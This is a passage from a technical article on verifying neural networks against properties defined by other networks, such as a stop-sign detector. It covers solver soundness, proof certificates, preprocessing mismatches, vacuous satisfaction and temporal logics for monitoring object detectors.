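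LSNC-ReLU gave the tools much more trouble, even though Ladner and colleagues list only 275 parameters for it. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything. Part of the explanation is the time limit, which averaged less than half a minute per query. The form of the property probably matters as well. Each query covers the states in a ring

c₁ < V(x) < c₂

where V is the Lyapunov function. V is itself a trained network, so a network's output determines which inputs the property covers, just as a detector's output does in the stop-sign rule. The verifier has to bound V accurately to know where the property applies, then relate it to the system's next state. Of the five merged benchmarks, this one most resembles a property with a neural predicate as its antecedent.

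The Isomorphic benchmark gives some idea of how much harder a second network makes verification. Its name matches the VNN-LIB 2.0 keyword for two networks of the same structure. α,β-CROWN settled all of its queries, PyRAT 80%, Vibecheck 76% and CORA 64%. On the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark, which had a similar time limit of about 100 seconds, the first three solvers settled all 186 queries and CORA settled 184. The two benchmarks test different properties, so the second network may not account for the whole difference.

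Every property in Monotonic was false, so the results show that five tools can find pairs of inputs that violate a property, but provide no evidence that any tool can prove a property.

### Network sizes and the number of free inputs

Three of the five merged benchmarks, LinearizeNN, Dist Shift and cGAN, use far larger networks than the 2022 NeSAL experiments. The biggest pair of networks in those experiments had about 33,500 parameters, whereas the largest cGAN network has 68 million. For comparison, the 2014 image classifier VGG16 has 138 million.

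| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Largest NeSAL pair, 2022 | 33,500 | 784 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 |
| Dist Shift | 342,000 to 855,000 | 8 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

Solvers made much of this progress because few inputs vary, at most eight in each of the five merged benchmarks. Dist Shift networks have 792 inputs, but 784 of them are the pixels of a fixed image. The cGAN queries also restrict the varying inputs to small ranges. The stop-sign rule in its detector form lacks these advantages, since every pixel of the image can take any value.

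A solver can handle a full-size network with many inputs if the changes to those inputs are small enough. For example, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 robustness queries about VGG16. Some let only one pixel of a fixed image vary, and others let all 150,528 inputs vary. Small changes leave most neurons decided, but a property that covers every image on which a detector fires would leave far more of them undecided.

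Traffic-sign networks closer to a practical size were harder. The competition included three classifiers with roughly 1 to 2 million parameters, which use only +1 and −1 as weights to save memory. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 queries about them, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. A network like these would be a natural choice for a specification network in a car with limited computing power.

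Object detectors can also add cases for the solver to check. The competition's version of YOLO, a family of networks that find objects in images, replaces most of the original YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. It divides each image into 13 × 13 cells and outputs five boxes per cell, 845 in total. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 queries that required at least one box to keep identifying the same object. A counterexample must make all 845 boxes fail at once, so the solver has a single list of constraints to check. If "at least one box contains a stop sign" were the antecedent of the braking rule, a counterexample could use any of the 845 boxes, and the solver would have to rule out each possibility.

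## What a proof with a neural predicate establishes

Suppose a solver answers "unsat" to the stop-sign query. An engineer would like to conclude that the driving network brakes whenever a stop sign is in view, but that conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The solver's answer is correct.
2. The query expresses the property that the engineer wrote.
3. The networks in the query compute the same outputs as the deployed ones.
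4. The detector fires on some of the images that matter.
5. The detector fires on every image that shows a stop sign.

The first three premises imply that the driving network f outputs "decelerate" on every permitted image that the detector g scores at 0.5 or more. This is a claim about the detector's output, and only the fifth premise connects it to stop signs. No solver can check that premise, because nobody has a formula for "this image shows a stop sign", so engineers have to support it with test images. The fourth premise matters because the property is true of any driving network if the detector never scores a permitted image at 0.5 or more.

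### Wrong answers from solvers

A bug can make a solver report a proof of a false property. Ladner and colleagues count "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for eight tools in the main track of the 2026 competition, where CE stands for counterexample:

| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
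| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on Dist Shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These published counts combine two kinds of error. A tool may report a violation without a valid counterexample, which wastes an engineer's time but doesn't create a false proof. It may also return "unsat" when a counterexample exists, and only this kind of error undermines the argument about stop signs.

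The counts can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they mark "unsat" as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a wrong "unsat" earns full points. SobolBox, which only samples inputs, earned points for nine "unsat" answers on the cGAN benchmark, one more than any other tool.

Something similar happened in 2023 with Marabou, the solver behind both NSV and Vehicle. It reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool had found a counterexample to contradict these results, but they later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) cite this case in *SoundnessBench* as a reason to build tests whose answers are known in advance.

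To plant a counterexample, Zhou and colleagues pick a random point near an input x₀ and train the network to put it in a chosen wrong class. The same training makes the network robust at other points near x₀, so that the quick attacks most verifiers try first do not find the planted counterexample. They keep the wrong class's lead small, because a large lead makes the point easier to find, and they discard any counterexample that a stronger attack finds. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes ordinary queries so that developers can't assume every property is false. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

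Every query in the 2025 competition's version of this benchmark had a counterexample, so according to Kaulen and colleagues, any "unsat" answer probably indicated a bug. In the 2026 version, only some queries had counterexamples, and five tools each proved 14 of the 60 properties. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60. Its only penalised answer in the track was on this benchmark, which its own developers had proposed.

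SAT ReLU also has known answers, since its designer generated 50 logical formulas with a solution and 50 without. Four tools got all 100 right. CORA proved all 50 true properties and refuted 49 of the false ones, so its penalised answer concerned a formula with a solution. The organisers may use such known answers to score future contests. But SoundnessBench contains only robustness properties of single classifiers, so it might not reveal a bug in the code that links a detector to a driving network.

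The organisers also tightened their checks on counterexamples in 2026. Earlier contests allowed small violations of the constraints to make up for rounding, but this changes the problem. For example, if y = max(x, 0) and x is between −1 and 1, then y always stays below 1.00005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the input x = 1.00005 would pass as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct.

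The new rule allows no tolerance on inputs, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because that software also rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the boundary could pass on one machine and fail on another.

### Proofs that a small program can check

An "unsat" answer comes with no input to test, so it needs a different kind of evidence. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a proof tree that verifiers can record when they split a query into cases. Each branching point is a case split, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers showing that the constraints in that case are contradictory.

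The one-neuron networks from earlier sections have a proof tree with two leaves. The detector is g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the controller is f = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5), and f must be at least 0.4 whenever g is at least 0.5. The tree splits on the detector's neuron. If the neuron is off, g is zero, which contradicts g ≥ 0.5. If it is on, the leaf contains these multipliers:

| Constraint | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
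|---|---|---|
| 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | The detector fires | 2 |
| x₂ − 1 ≤ 0 | The range of x₂ | 2 |
| 2x₁ − 0.5 − f ≤ 0 | A ReLU's output is at least its input | 1 |
| f − 0.4 < 0 | The negated postcondition | 1 |

Multiplying each line and adding the results cancels x₁, x₂ and f, and leaves 0.1 < 0. This is false, so no input satisfies all four constraints.

A checker has to confirm that the constraints come from the query, that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. These checks do not depend on how the solver found the multipliers, so the checker can be much smaller than the solver. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions and checking them with exact arithmetic, so that nobody has to trust the solver.

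Marabou can produce proof trees, but its built-in checker uses floating-point numbers and can itself make rounding errors. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a second checker for Marabou's proofs, written in Imandra, which computes exactly but runs more slowly. The size of the tree is another obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that it depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A product query contains the neurons of every network in the property, so its proofs could be especially long. The competition did not require proofs of "unsat" in 2026, and its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

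### Queries that differ from the written property

If a query misstates the intended property, a correct answer to it does not show that the car behaves as intended. The stop-sign query in VNN-LIB 2.0 uses "or" to join the three ways another command can outrank "decelerate". If the query used "and" instead, a counterexample would have to rank all three commands above "decelerate". A network that accelerates at every stop sign could then pass, as long as it never scores "left" above "decelerate". The solver would correctly answer "unsat", and checking its proof would not reveal the mistake.

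Other mistakes arise from the embedding gap, the difference between the property people understand and the one the solver checks. Software resizes and scales a camera frame before it reaches a network, and another program turns the network's scores into a brake command. Alberti and colleagues note that such scaling usually happens at runtime and is not part of the network file.

Daggitt and colleagues bridge the gap with three separate claims. Let e be the steps before the network f and u the steps after it, so that the complete component computes u(f(e(frame))). The claims are

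- the network f has a property Ξ, stated in scaled numbers
- if any network has property Ξ, the complete component has a property Φ, stated in terms people understand
- if the component has property Φ, the whole system has the property Ψ that engineers care about

A neural network verifier proves the first claim. For the stop-sign rule, Φ could be "the component sends a braking command whenever the detector fires", and Ψ could be "the car stops before the line". Proving the third claim therefore requires facts about the brakes, the road and the car's speed, which are not in the solver's query.

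A neural predicate adds a second network with its own preparation steps. If e_f and e_g prepare the frame for the driving network and the detector, the property should be

for every frame p, if g(e_g(p)) ≥ 0.5 then f(e_f(p)) = decelerate

The driving network takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the detector takes values from −1 to 1. If a query omits the conversion between them, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes light grey in the detector's input, at three quarters of full brightness, and the detector never receives a pixel darker than mid-grey. It might not fire on any such image, and the solver would then return "unsat" because of the scaling mistake.

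The conversion can also add inputs that cannot occur. A camera might record 256 brightness levels, whereas the query allows every number between 0 and 1. A proof still holds, because the query covers every level the camera can record. But a counterexample may fall between two levels, so engineers should round it to values the camera can record and run both networks again.

### Differences between the verified and deployed networks

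Even a correct query may come with the wrong network file. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways exporting a network can change it. Some export tools record only the operations the network performs on one sample input. If its code brightens dark images first and the sample is bright, the exported file may lack that step. Engineers can also mix up the order of an array's dimensions, or export a network in training mode instead of the mode it uses on the road. The solver can still produce a valid proof, but the proof will be about a different computation.

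The TorchLean framework lets engineers define a network once in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and use that definition both to run the network and to check bounds on its outputs. This removes some of the conversions, but fast code for graphics processors still runs outside Lean, and George and colleagues explicitly assume that it is correct.

Rounding creates a further difference, because deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In 32-bit floating point, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ equals 0, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The result therefore depends on the order of operations, which an ONNX file does not fully specify and parallel hardware may change.

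According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Jia and Rinard (2021) presented an algorithm that finds floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers have proved over the real numbers. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. Verifiers that ignore rounding cannot detect these backdoors. Ordinary differences can also add up, and in one study accuracy differed by 6% when the researchers included camera noise and image processing along with the network.

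Anyone who writes a specification with the `real` type in VNN-LIB 2.0 explicitly assumes exact arithmetic and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network. Roy and colleagues preferred this to excluding the many solvers that work with real numbers. The type does not make the proof safer, but an engineer who sees it can tell that rounding still needs attention. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

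If engineers can show that rounding changes each score by at most r, they can prove a stricter property over the real numbers:

if g(x) ≥ 0.5 − r then f₃(x) > f_j(x) + 2r for every other command j

Here f₃ is the score for "decelerate". The lower threshold covers images on which the detector fires only because of rounding. The margin of 2r covers the errors in the two command scores being compared. Finding a reliable r is the difficult part, because it must hold for every permitted image on the car's hardware.

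The detector may be used only in the specification and never run in the car. Its exact outputs still matter because the evidence that it recognises stop signs comes from running it on test images, so the detector in the query has to match the one that engineers tested.

### Missed signs and false alarms

Suppose the proof holds for the deployed driving network and the tested detector. Then the driving network brakes whenever the detector detects a sign, so if the network fails to brake for a sign, the detector must have missed it. The share of signs that the driving network fails to brake for is therefore at most the share that the detector misses.

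Engineers can estimate how often a detector misses stop signs by testing it on randomly chosen pictures of them. If it finds the sign in all of 3,000 pictures, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000. For n pictures with no misses, the limit is about 3/n. This estimate applies only to signs and conditions like those in the pictures, so a detector tested in summer may do much worse in snow.

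If the driving network braked for all of the same 3,000 pictures, they could support the same estimate for it without any proof. The proof adds a guarantee that the driving network brakes for every picture in which the detector recognises a sign, including unusual pictures that nobody collected.

False alarms, such as the detector classifying a red balloon as a stop sign, do not weaken the conclusion about stop signs, but they can make a solver reject a good driving network. If engineers then retrain the network until the property holds, they may teach it to brake for balloons, which is dangerous when another car is close behind.

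Lowering the detector's threshold reduces missed signs but increases false alarms. A proof at a threshold of 0.3 also covers every image that scores 0.5, so engineers can look for the lowest threshold at which the property still holds. At a threshold of zero, a detector whose scores are never negative would miss no signs, but the driving network would have to brake all the time.

A second detector can also reduce the number of missed signs:

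if g₁(x) ≥ 0.5 or g₂(x) ≥ 0.5 then f(x) = decelerate

If each detector misses 5% of signs and their mistakes are independent, the two together miss only 0.25%. Half-hidden or dirty signs are hard for any detector, so the real figure would probably be higher. The driving network would also have to brake for either detector's false alarms, and the solver would have a third network to analyse.

### Can a learned detector serve as a specification?

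Xie and colleagues call specification networks "proxies" for concepts that nobody can write down. One argument for them is that a detector has an easier task than a driving network because it answers a single yes-or-no question. It can therefore be smaller, and people can label its test images without deciding how a car should drive. Training the detector separately also makes it less likely to miss the same signs as the driving network.

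Another argument is that a neural predicate can be reused. Xie and colleagues propose public repositories and official reference networks, but do not spell this argument out. Experts could examine one stop-sign detector thoroughly, and many manufacturers could then verify their driving networks against it. Each manufacturer would need a new proof for each new network, but would not need to investigate again what the detector recognises.

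The objection is that the detector is still a learned approximation. Engineers wanted a proof because they did not trust a neural network that had learned from examples to recognise stop signs, and the specification now relies on another such network. Xie and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote to their property P1, where they note that a specification network decides an image's class in place of its actual label. An autoencoder meant to identify the inputs that a network will encounter in use has the same weakness. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases those inputs have no precise mathematical definition.

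Critics of learned specifications still have to offer an alternative. Seshia and Sadigh argued in 2016 that formalising a task such as recognising objects in images may be impossible, and Xie and colleagues cite this argument to explain their use of a detector. They also cite *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper by Seshia and colleagues, as the first comprehensive survey of properties for neural networks. The survey's nine categories include robustness, fairness and system-level specifications.

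A system-level specification can sometimes avoid using the detector. For example, it could require a simulated car to stop before the line at every junction with a stop sign. The simulator places the signs, so it has their positions and does not need to recognise them in an image. But the result depends on how well the simulator represents real roads and cameras, and it covers only the scenes the simulator can produce.

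The objection shows that the solver has not proved anything about stop signs themselves. The proof can still be useful because it replaces a question about the driving network with a narrower one about the detector. This helps only if engineers have better evidence about the detector than about the driving network. If the detector misses one sign in 20 and tests show that the driving network fails on one in 1,000, the proof gives a much weaker limit on the failure rate than the tests do.

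## Properties that hold because the detector never fires

If a stop-sign detector never fires, the rule "if the detector fires, the driving network must brake" is true of every driving network, including one that accelerates at every sign. A solver searching for a counterexample would correctly return "unsat", because any counterexample must include an image on which the detector fires. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that a conditional property is true only because its antecedent (the "if" part) is never true.

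### A test from model checking

The problem became well known in model checking, in which a program checks a requirement against a model of a system's possible behaviour. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) gives the example of a system that must eventually acknowledge every request. If a modelling error prevents any request from occurring, the model satisfies the requirement vacuously, and the check doesn't show how the system responds to a request. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh (2001), who developed an early method for detecting such cases, wrote that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs.

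These passes are easy to overlook. Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) that when a property is false, a model checker returns a counterexample that engineers can examine, but when it is true, most model checkers return only the verdict. By their definition, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula is true and at least one part of it has no effect on the verdict. A part that occurs once has no effect if replacing it with "true" gives the same verdict as replacing it with "false".

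For the property "if A then B", the test works out as follows:

- Replacing B with "true" makes the property true automatically, and replacing it with "false" turns the property into "A never happens". B therefore has no effect exactly when A is never true.
- Replacing A with "false" makes the property true automatically, and replacing it with "true" turns the property into "B always holds". A therefore has no effect exactly when B always holds.

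So the test also catches a driving network that brakes on every image. That network satisfies the stop-sign rule whatever the detector does.

Purandare and Somenzi write in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that vacuous properties often signal a problem in the model, its environment or the property itself. When the predicate is a neural network, the problem may be a bad detector, a set of permitted images that contains no stop signs, or a threshold that is too high.

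### How the threshold and the region decide the verdict

The detector and controller with one neuron each can illustrate the last two problems. They are

g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and f = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The property is that f is at least 0.4 whenever g is at least t. Because x₂ is at most 1, the detector can reach t only if x₁ is at least t. The lowest value of f among the inputs that fire is therefore 2t − 0.5 for the thresholds below that the detector can reach. This equals 0.4 when t is 0.45. The inputs that fire form a triangle with area (1 − t)²/2.

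| Threshold t | Property | Share of the square on which the detector fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | False, for example at (0.3, 1), where f = 0.1 | 24.5% |
| 0.45 | True | 15.1% |
| 0.5 | True | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | True | 0.5% |
| 1.1 | Vacuously true | None, since g never exceeds 1 |

Raising the threshold can only remove inputs from the requirement. An engineer who keeps raising it until the solver returns "unsat" will always succeed eventually, if only because the detector stops firing. With the threshold at 0.9, the property passes Kupferman and Vardi's test, since both of its parts affect whether it holds, but it constrains the controller on only one input in 200. Their test gives a yes-or-no answer, so it does not flag properties that are almost vacuous.

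Vacuity also depends on the region the query covers. Suppose an engineer checks only the inputs within 0.05 of (0.6, 0.6). The sum x₁ + x₂ is then at most 1.3, so g is at most 0.3. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so even a controller that always outputs 0 passes. On the whole square, that controller would fail at (0.5, 1).

A verifier can prove the property in this small region by applying interval arithmetic to the detector, without analysing the controller. An unusually fast "unsat" can therefore be a warning that the property holds only because the detector never fires.

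### Why a neural antecedent hides the problem

When an antecedent is a condition like "the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away", an engineer can check whether it is ever true by comparing the number with the range of distances in the query. The one-neuron detector is nearly as easy to check. But when a detector has thousands of neurons, nobody can tell from its weights or the 0.5 threshold whether any permitted image scores that high.

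A property whose antecedent is built from concepts can also hold only because the antecedent is never true. Mangal and colleagues tried to check properties such as "if ears are the strongest concept, the classifier does not answer 'truck'". In a small region around the embeddings of truck images, ears might never be the strongest concept. The property would then hold there even for a classifier that always answers "truck".

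The form of a NeSAL property can make the problem harder to notice. *VerusEval* (2026), which concerns program specifications written by language models, points out that every program satisfies a specification whose precondition is never true or whose postcondition is always true. In NeSAL, the detector's condition is part of the postcondition, so a detector that never fires makes the postcondition always true. A tool that only checked whether some input satisfies the precondition would miss the problem, because every image satisfies the precondition "true".

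### A second query about the antecedent

The basic check is to ask a solver whether the antecedent can be true at all:

is there a permitted input x such that g(x) ≥ t?

For the one-neuron detector, the solver could return (0.5, 1) at a threshold of 0.5 and would return "unsat" at 1.1. To turn the stop-sign query in VNN-LIB 2.0 into this check, an engineer removes the driving network and every line that mentions it, then limits the detector's pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

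This time the engineer hopes for "sat". The solver then returns a witness, which is an input that makes the antecedent true, and running the detector once on that input confirms it. Programs that search without proving anything, such as adversarial attacks, are therefore safe to use for finding witnesses. If they find none, only a sound verifier can establish that none exists.

No quick test for vacuity works for every network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) uses vacuity to prove that checking rules is hard. A rule with an impossible conclusion holds only if its condition can never be true, so anyone who could check all such rules quickly could also solve hard logical puzzles quickly. However, testing whether the condition can be true doesn't involve the network under verification. In the 2022 traffic-sign experiments, this test would have covered 15 hidden neurons instead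 of 51, reducing the worst case from about 2 × 10^15 cases to 32,768.

The check has to include the whole antecedent. Suppose a property applies only when the one-neuron detector scores at least 0.5 and an autoencoder accepts the input. The detector scores at least 0.5 only when x₁ is at least 0.5, and the autoencoder accepts only inputs with x₁ below 0.4. Each condition can be true separately, but no input satisfies both.

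The main weakness of this check is that the witness may be noise that no camera would record. A detector could fire on a meaningless pattern of pixels yet miss every photograph of a stop sign. The check would still return "sat", but engineers would learn nothing from the proof about how the car responds to signs.

### Finding realistic witnesses

The simplest remedy is to run the detector on real stop-sign photographs that lie within the query's region. If it fires on one of them, the antecedent is satisfiable and that photograph is a realistic witness. For a query about small changes to one photograph, the engineer can start with that photograph. Running the detector on many photographs also shows how many signs it misses. This matters because a detector that fires on only one stop-sign photograph in 1,000 passes the satisfiability check but is almost useless as a specification.

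Photographs may not be available for every region. A solver can then search for a witness that an autoencoder a rebuilds well:

is there an x such that g(x) ≥ t and d(x, a(x)) ≤ ε?

This adds another network to the query, and the witness may still show no sign. With a generator G, the solver searches over the generator's inputs instead:

is there a z in Z such that g(G(z)) ≥ t?

An engineer can look at the image G(z) and judge whether it shows a stop sign. If it does not, either the generator or the detector has failed.

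Using a generator without a detector avoids an empty antecedent. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) considers the requirement that a controller always choose a right turn when the image indicates one, and checks a combined network whose inputs are latent variables. A box of latent values always contains some points, so the query cannot pass merely because there are no inputs to check. However, the images generated from that box might not indicate a right turn.

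### How often the detector fires

A single input on which the detector fires does not show how much of the input set the property constrains. Probabilistic verification can show this, because it bounds the probability that a network's output satisfies a condition when the inputs follow a given distribution. Researchers usually use it to check that a network is safe, but the condition can also be "the detector fires".

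*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) divides the inputs into boxes and bounds the output in each. The method adds a box's probability to the lower limit if the condition holds throughout the box, and subtracts it from the upper limit if the condition fails throughout. It splits the undecided boxes further.

If inputs are spread evenly over the square, the one-neuron detector with a threshold of 0.45 fires on 15.1% of them. With 16 equal boxes, the detector always fires in one and might fire in five others, so the share must be between 6.25% and 37.5%. With 64 boxes, the limits tighten to 9.4% and 23.4%. Both lower limits are above zero, so either one proves that the property is not vacuous.

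These limits are guaranteed, unlike estimates from random samples. On a set of ACAS Xu problems, which have five inputs, the method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. But dividing the input ranges does not scale to images with hundreds of pixels. The problem is also #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Because of this difficulty, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) accept statistical guarantees in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. They use randomised decision trees to find input regions where an output condition holds, which could locate the regions where a detector fires.

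How often a detector fires depends heavily on the input distribution. If every pixel varies independently, even an excellent stop-sign detector should almost never fire, because random pixels almost never resemble a sign. A generator provides a more useful distribution. At a threshold of 0.9, the one-neuron detector fires on 0.5% of the square. With the earlier generator G(z) = (1, 0.5 + z/2), it fires for 20% of the generator's inputs, because g = 0.5 + z/2 is at least 0.9 whenever z is at least 0.8.

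A property is not necessarily vacuous when the detector fires on a zero share of the input area. At a threshold of exactly 1, the detector fires only at the corner (1, 1), which is a single point and has no area.

### The 50 traffic-sign proofs

The 50 traffic-sign proofs concern property P1, which requires the classifier f to output class c whenever the detector g recognises class c. Xie and colleagues suspected that g had failed to detect the class, but they do not report checking whether g can fire on real images, or on any input at all.

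For the handwritten digits, the solver found counterexamples in 49 of the 50 P1 tasks. A counterexample is an image on which the detector g fires and f gives the wrong answer, so the detectors in those 49 tasks can fire. The solver found no counterexamples in the traffic-sign tasks, so those results don't show whether the detectors there can fire.

The precondition makes vacuity more plausible. It was "true", so f had to output c for every combination of pixels that g accepted, including noise. None of the 49 digit classifiers did this, so it would be surprising if 50 traffic-sign classifiers did, unless their detectors accepted few or no inputs.

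Training could easily produce a detector that never fires. If the training set had equal numbers of all 43 types of sign, a detector for one type could output "no" every time and still be right on 42 images out of 43, or 97.7%. A high accuracy score would not rule out vacuity, so engineers would need to know how often the detector fires on images of the sign it is meant to detect.

P1 would also hold if f always output c. This is less likely to explain all 50 proofs, because the tasks covered ten classes and each classifier would have had to always output the class in its own task.

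None of this proves that the 50 results are vacuous. Xie and colleagues published the detectors, so anyone could quickly run each one on test images of its class. If a detector fires even once, the antecedent in that task is satisfiable. If it never fires, a solver could check whether any input makes it fire. Without such a check, the 50 proofs are not evidence that the classifiers recognise traffic signs.

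### Vacuity in rules about time

Whether a rule about a drive is vacuous can depend on the recording. If a recorded drive passes no stop signs and the stop-sign detector never fires, the drive satisfies the rule "whenever the detector fires, the car brakes within a second", but it provides no evidence about braking.

Dokhanchi and colleagues call such a recording a vacuous signal. To find one, they replace the rule with the claim that its antecedent is never true, and check whether the recording satisfies that claim. The claim must cover exactly the period in which the antecedent matters. Suppose an event between seconds 1 and 2 starts a second rule, which applies from 4 to 6 seconds after the event. The second rule's antecedent matters only between seconds 5 and 8, so a recording in which it is true only at second 3 is still vacuous.

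In simulations of a car's automatic transmission, one requirement forbade a shift from gear two to gear one and back within 2.5 seconds. In 1,989 of 2,000 runs, the car never shifted from gear two to gear one in the relevant period, so the requirement held vacuously and only 11 runs tested it. For two other requirements, 1,994 and 1,996 of 2,000 runs were vacuous, and for the fourth, 97 of 307 were. Counting vacuous runs as passed tests would greatly overstate the evidence that the car meets these requirements.

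A rule can also be true of every possible recording. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people to formalise the requirement that a car exceed a speed of 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stay above it for 20 seconds. One person with a background in formal logic wrote, in effect:

at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is above 100, it stays above 100 for 20 seconds

The rule is true if the car is at or below 100 at any moment in the 30 seconds, because the "if" part is then false. It is also true if the car is above 100 throughout, since the speed then stays above 100 for 20 seconds from the start. The writer should have used "and" instead of "if". One of the transmission requirements, from an earlier benchmark, has the same form. It is meant to require the car to reach a speed of 80 within ten seconds, but a car that never moves satisfies it.

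Such mistakes were common among 87 formulas from an earlier study, in which people wrote requirements with a graphical tool. Dokhanchi and colleagues' program found that five were impossible to satisfy or always true, nine contained a redundant part, and five others were vacuous for every system.

Neural predicates would make this kind of debugging harder. To find vacuous parts, the program has to check which conditions can be true together. For "speed above 100" and "speed above 80", it can do this with simple arithmetic. For a stop-sign detector and a pedestrian detector, it would need a query containing both networks.

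Vacuity is particularly misleading when the detector is the system being tested. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives the requirement that whenever a car's perception system detects a new object, it must assign the object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. A system that detects nothing satisfies this requirement. Engineers must therefore also require the system to detect the objects that are present, and checking that usually takes labelled data.

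### Vacuity checks in current tools

According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity after a property passes. MELA, a newer research tool described in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026), learns a model of a machine and its control software, then checks requirements against the model. If a conditional requirement passes but its antecedent can never occur, MELA reports "vacuous satisfaction" as a separate verdict. *LASA* (2025) applies Kupferman and Vardi's vacuity test to hardware properties written with the help of a language model.

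No comparable work on neural network verification appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The rules of the 2026 verification competition, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, award ten points for a correct proof and do not mention vacuity. This omission does little harm for most benchmarks, because their preconditions are ranges of numbers that are plainly not empty.

In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, each query covers only the states where a trained network V has a value between c₁ and c₂. To show that such states exist, it is enough to find one permitted state where V is below c₁ and another where it is above c₂. V is continuous, so it must take a value in the required range somewhere on the line between them. If a benchmark's antecedent is a stop-sign detector, the designer could supply a photograph from the permitted set on which the detector fires.

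## Temporal logics over the output of object detectors

A detector can reliably detect cyclists in photographs and still miss a cyclist in a single frame of a video. Its output for that frame looks like its output for an empty road, and only the frames before and after reveal the mistake. The stop-sign rule cannot express this kind of error because it never compares frames.

Such errors matter because a car uses the sequence of frames to predict where people and vehicles will go next. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the example of a self-driving Uber car's 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but its perception system did not settle on one class for them, so the car could not predict their path.

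Three logics can state rules about sequences of detections. Engineers use them for monitoring rather than proof, so a verdict covers only the frames received. These rules mostly test the detector itself, whereas in the stop-sign rule the detector helps define what a driving network must do.

### Rules about a stream of frames

The monitor receives a stream of frames, each of which is a list of detected objects. An object usually has an identity, a class, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a box around it in pixels:

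(7, cyclist, 0.82, [124, 479, 382, 690])

The detector supplies the class, confidence and box. A second program, the tracker, supplies the identity, a number that should stay the same for an object in every frame.

Temporal operators turn a condition on one frame into a condition on the stream:

| Operator | Symbol | True at a frame if |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | □A | A is true at this frame and at every later one |
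| Eventually A | ◇A | A is true at this frame or at some later one |
| Next A | ○A | There is a next frame and A is true there |
| A until B | A U B | B is true at this frame or a later one, and A is true at every frame before that |

The formula "(class unknown) U (class known)" requires the system to classify an object at some point and allows it to output "unknown" before then.

Engineers have long used temporal operators to test control systems. Metric Temporal Logic and Signal Temporal Logic add time limits to these operators, such as "within 1.5 seconds", and apply them to a fixed set of signals like speed and steering angle. But one camera frame may contain two cyclists and the next five. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) point out in *PerceMon* that these logics cannot handle arbitrarily many objects per frame or compare objects in different frames.

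### Timed Quality Temporal Logic

Adel Dokhanchi and three colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 to remove both limits. The same four researchers set out its details in a patent application: Fainekos, Amor and colleagues (2020), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, define formulas from these parts:

- conditions on objects, such as C(x, id) = cyclist for the class of an object in frame x, or P(x, id) > 0.7 for its confidence
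- "not", "or" and "until", which are enough to define "and", "if ... then", "always" and "eventually"
- the freeze operator "x.", which stores the number of the current frame in x
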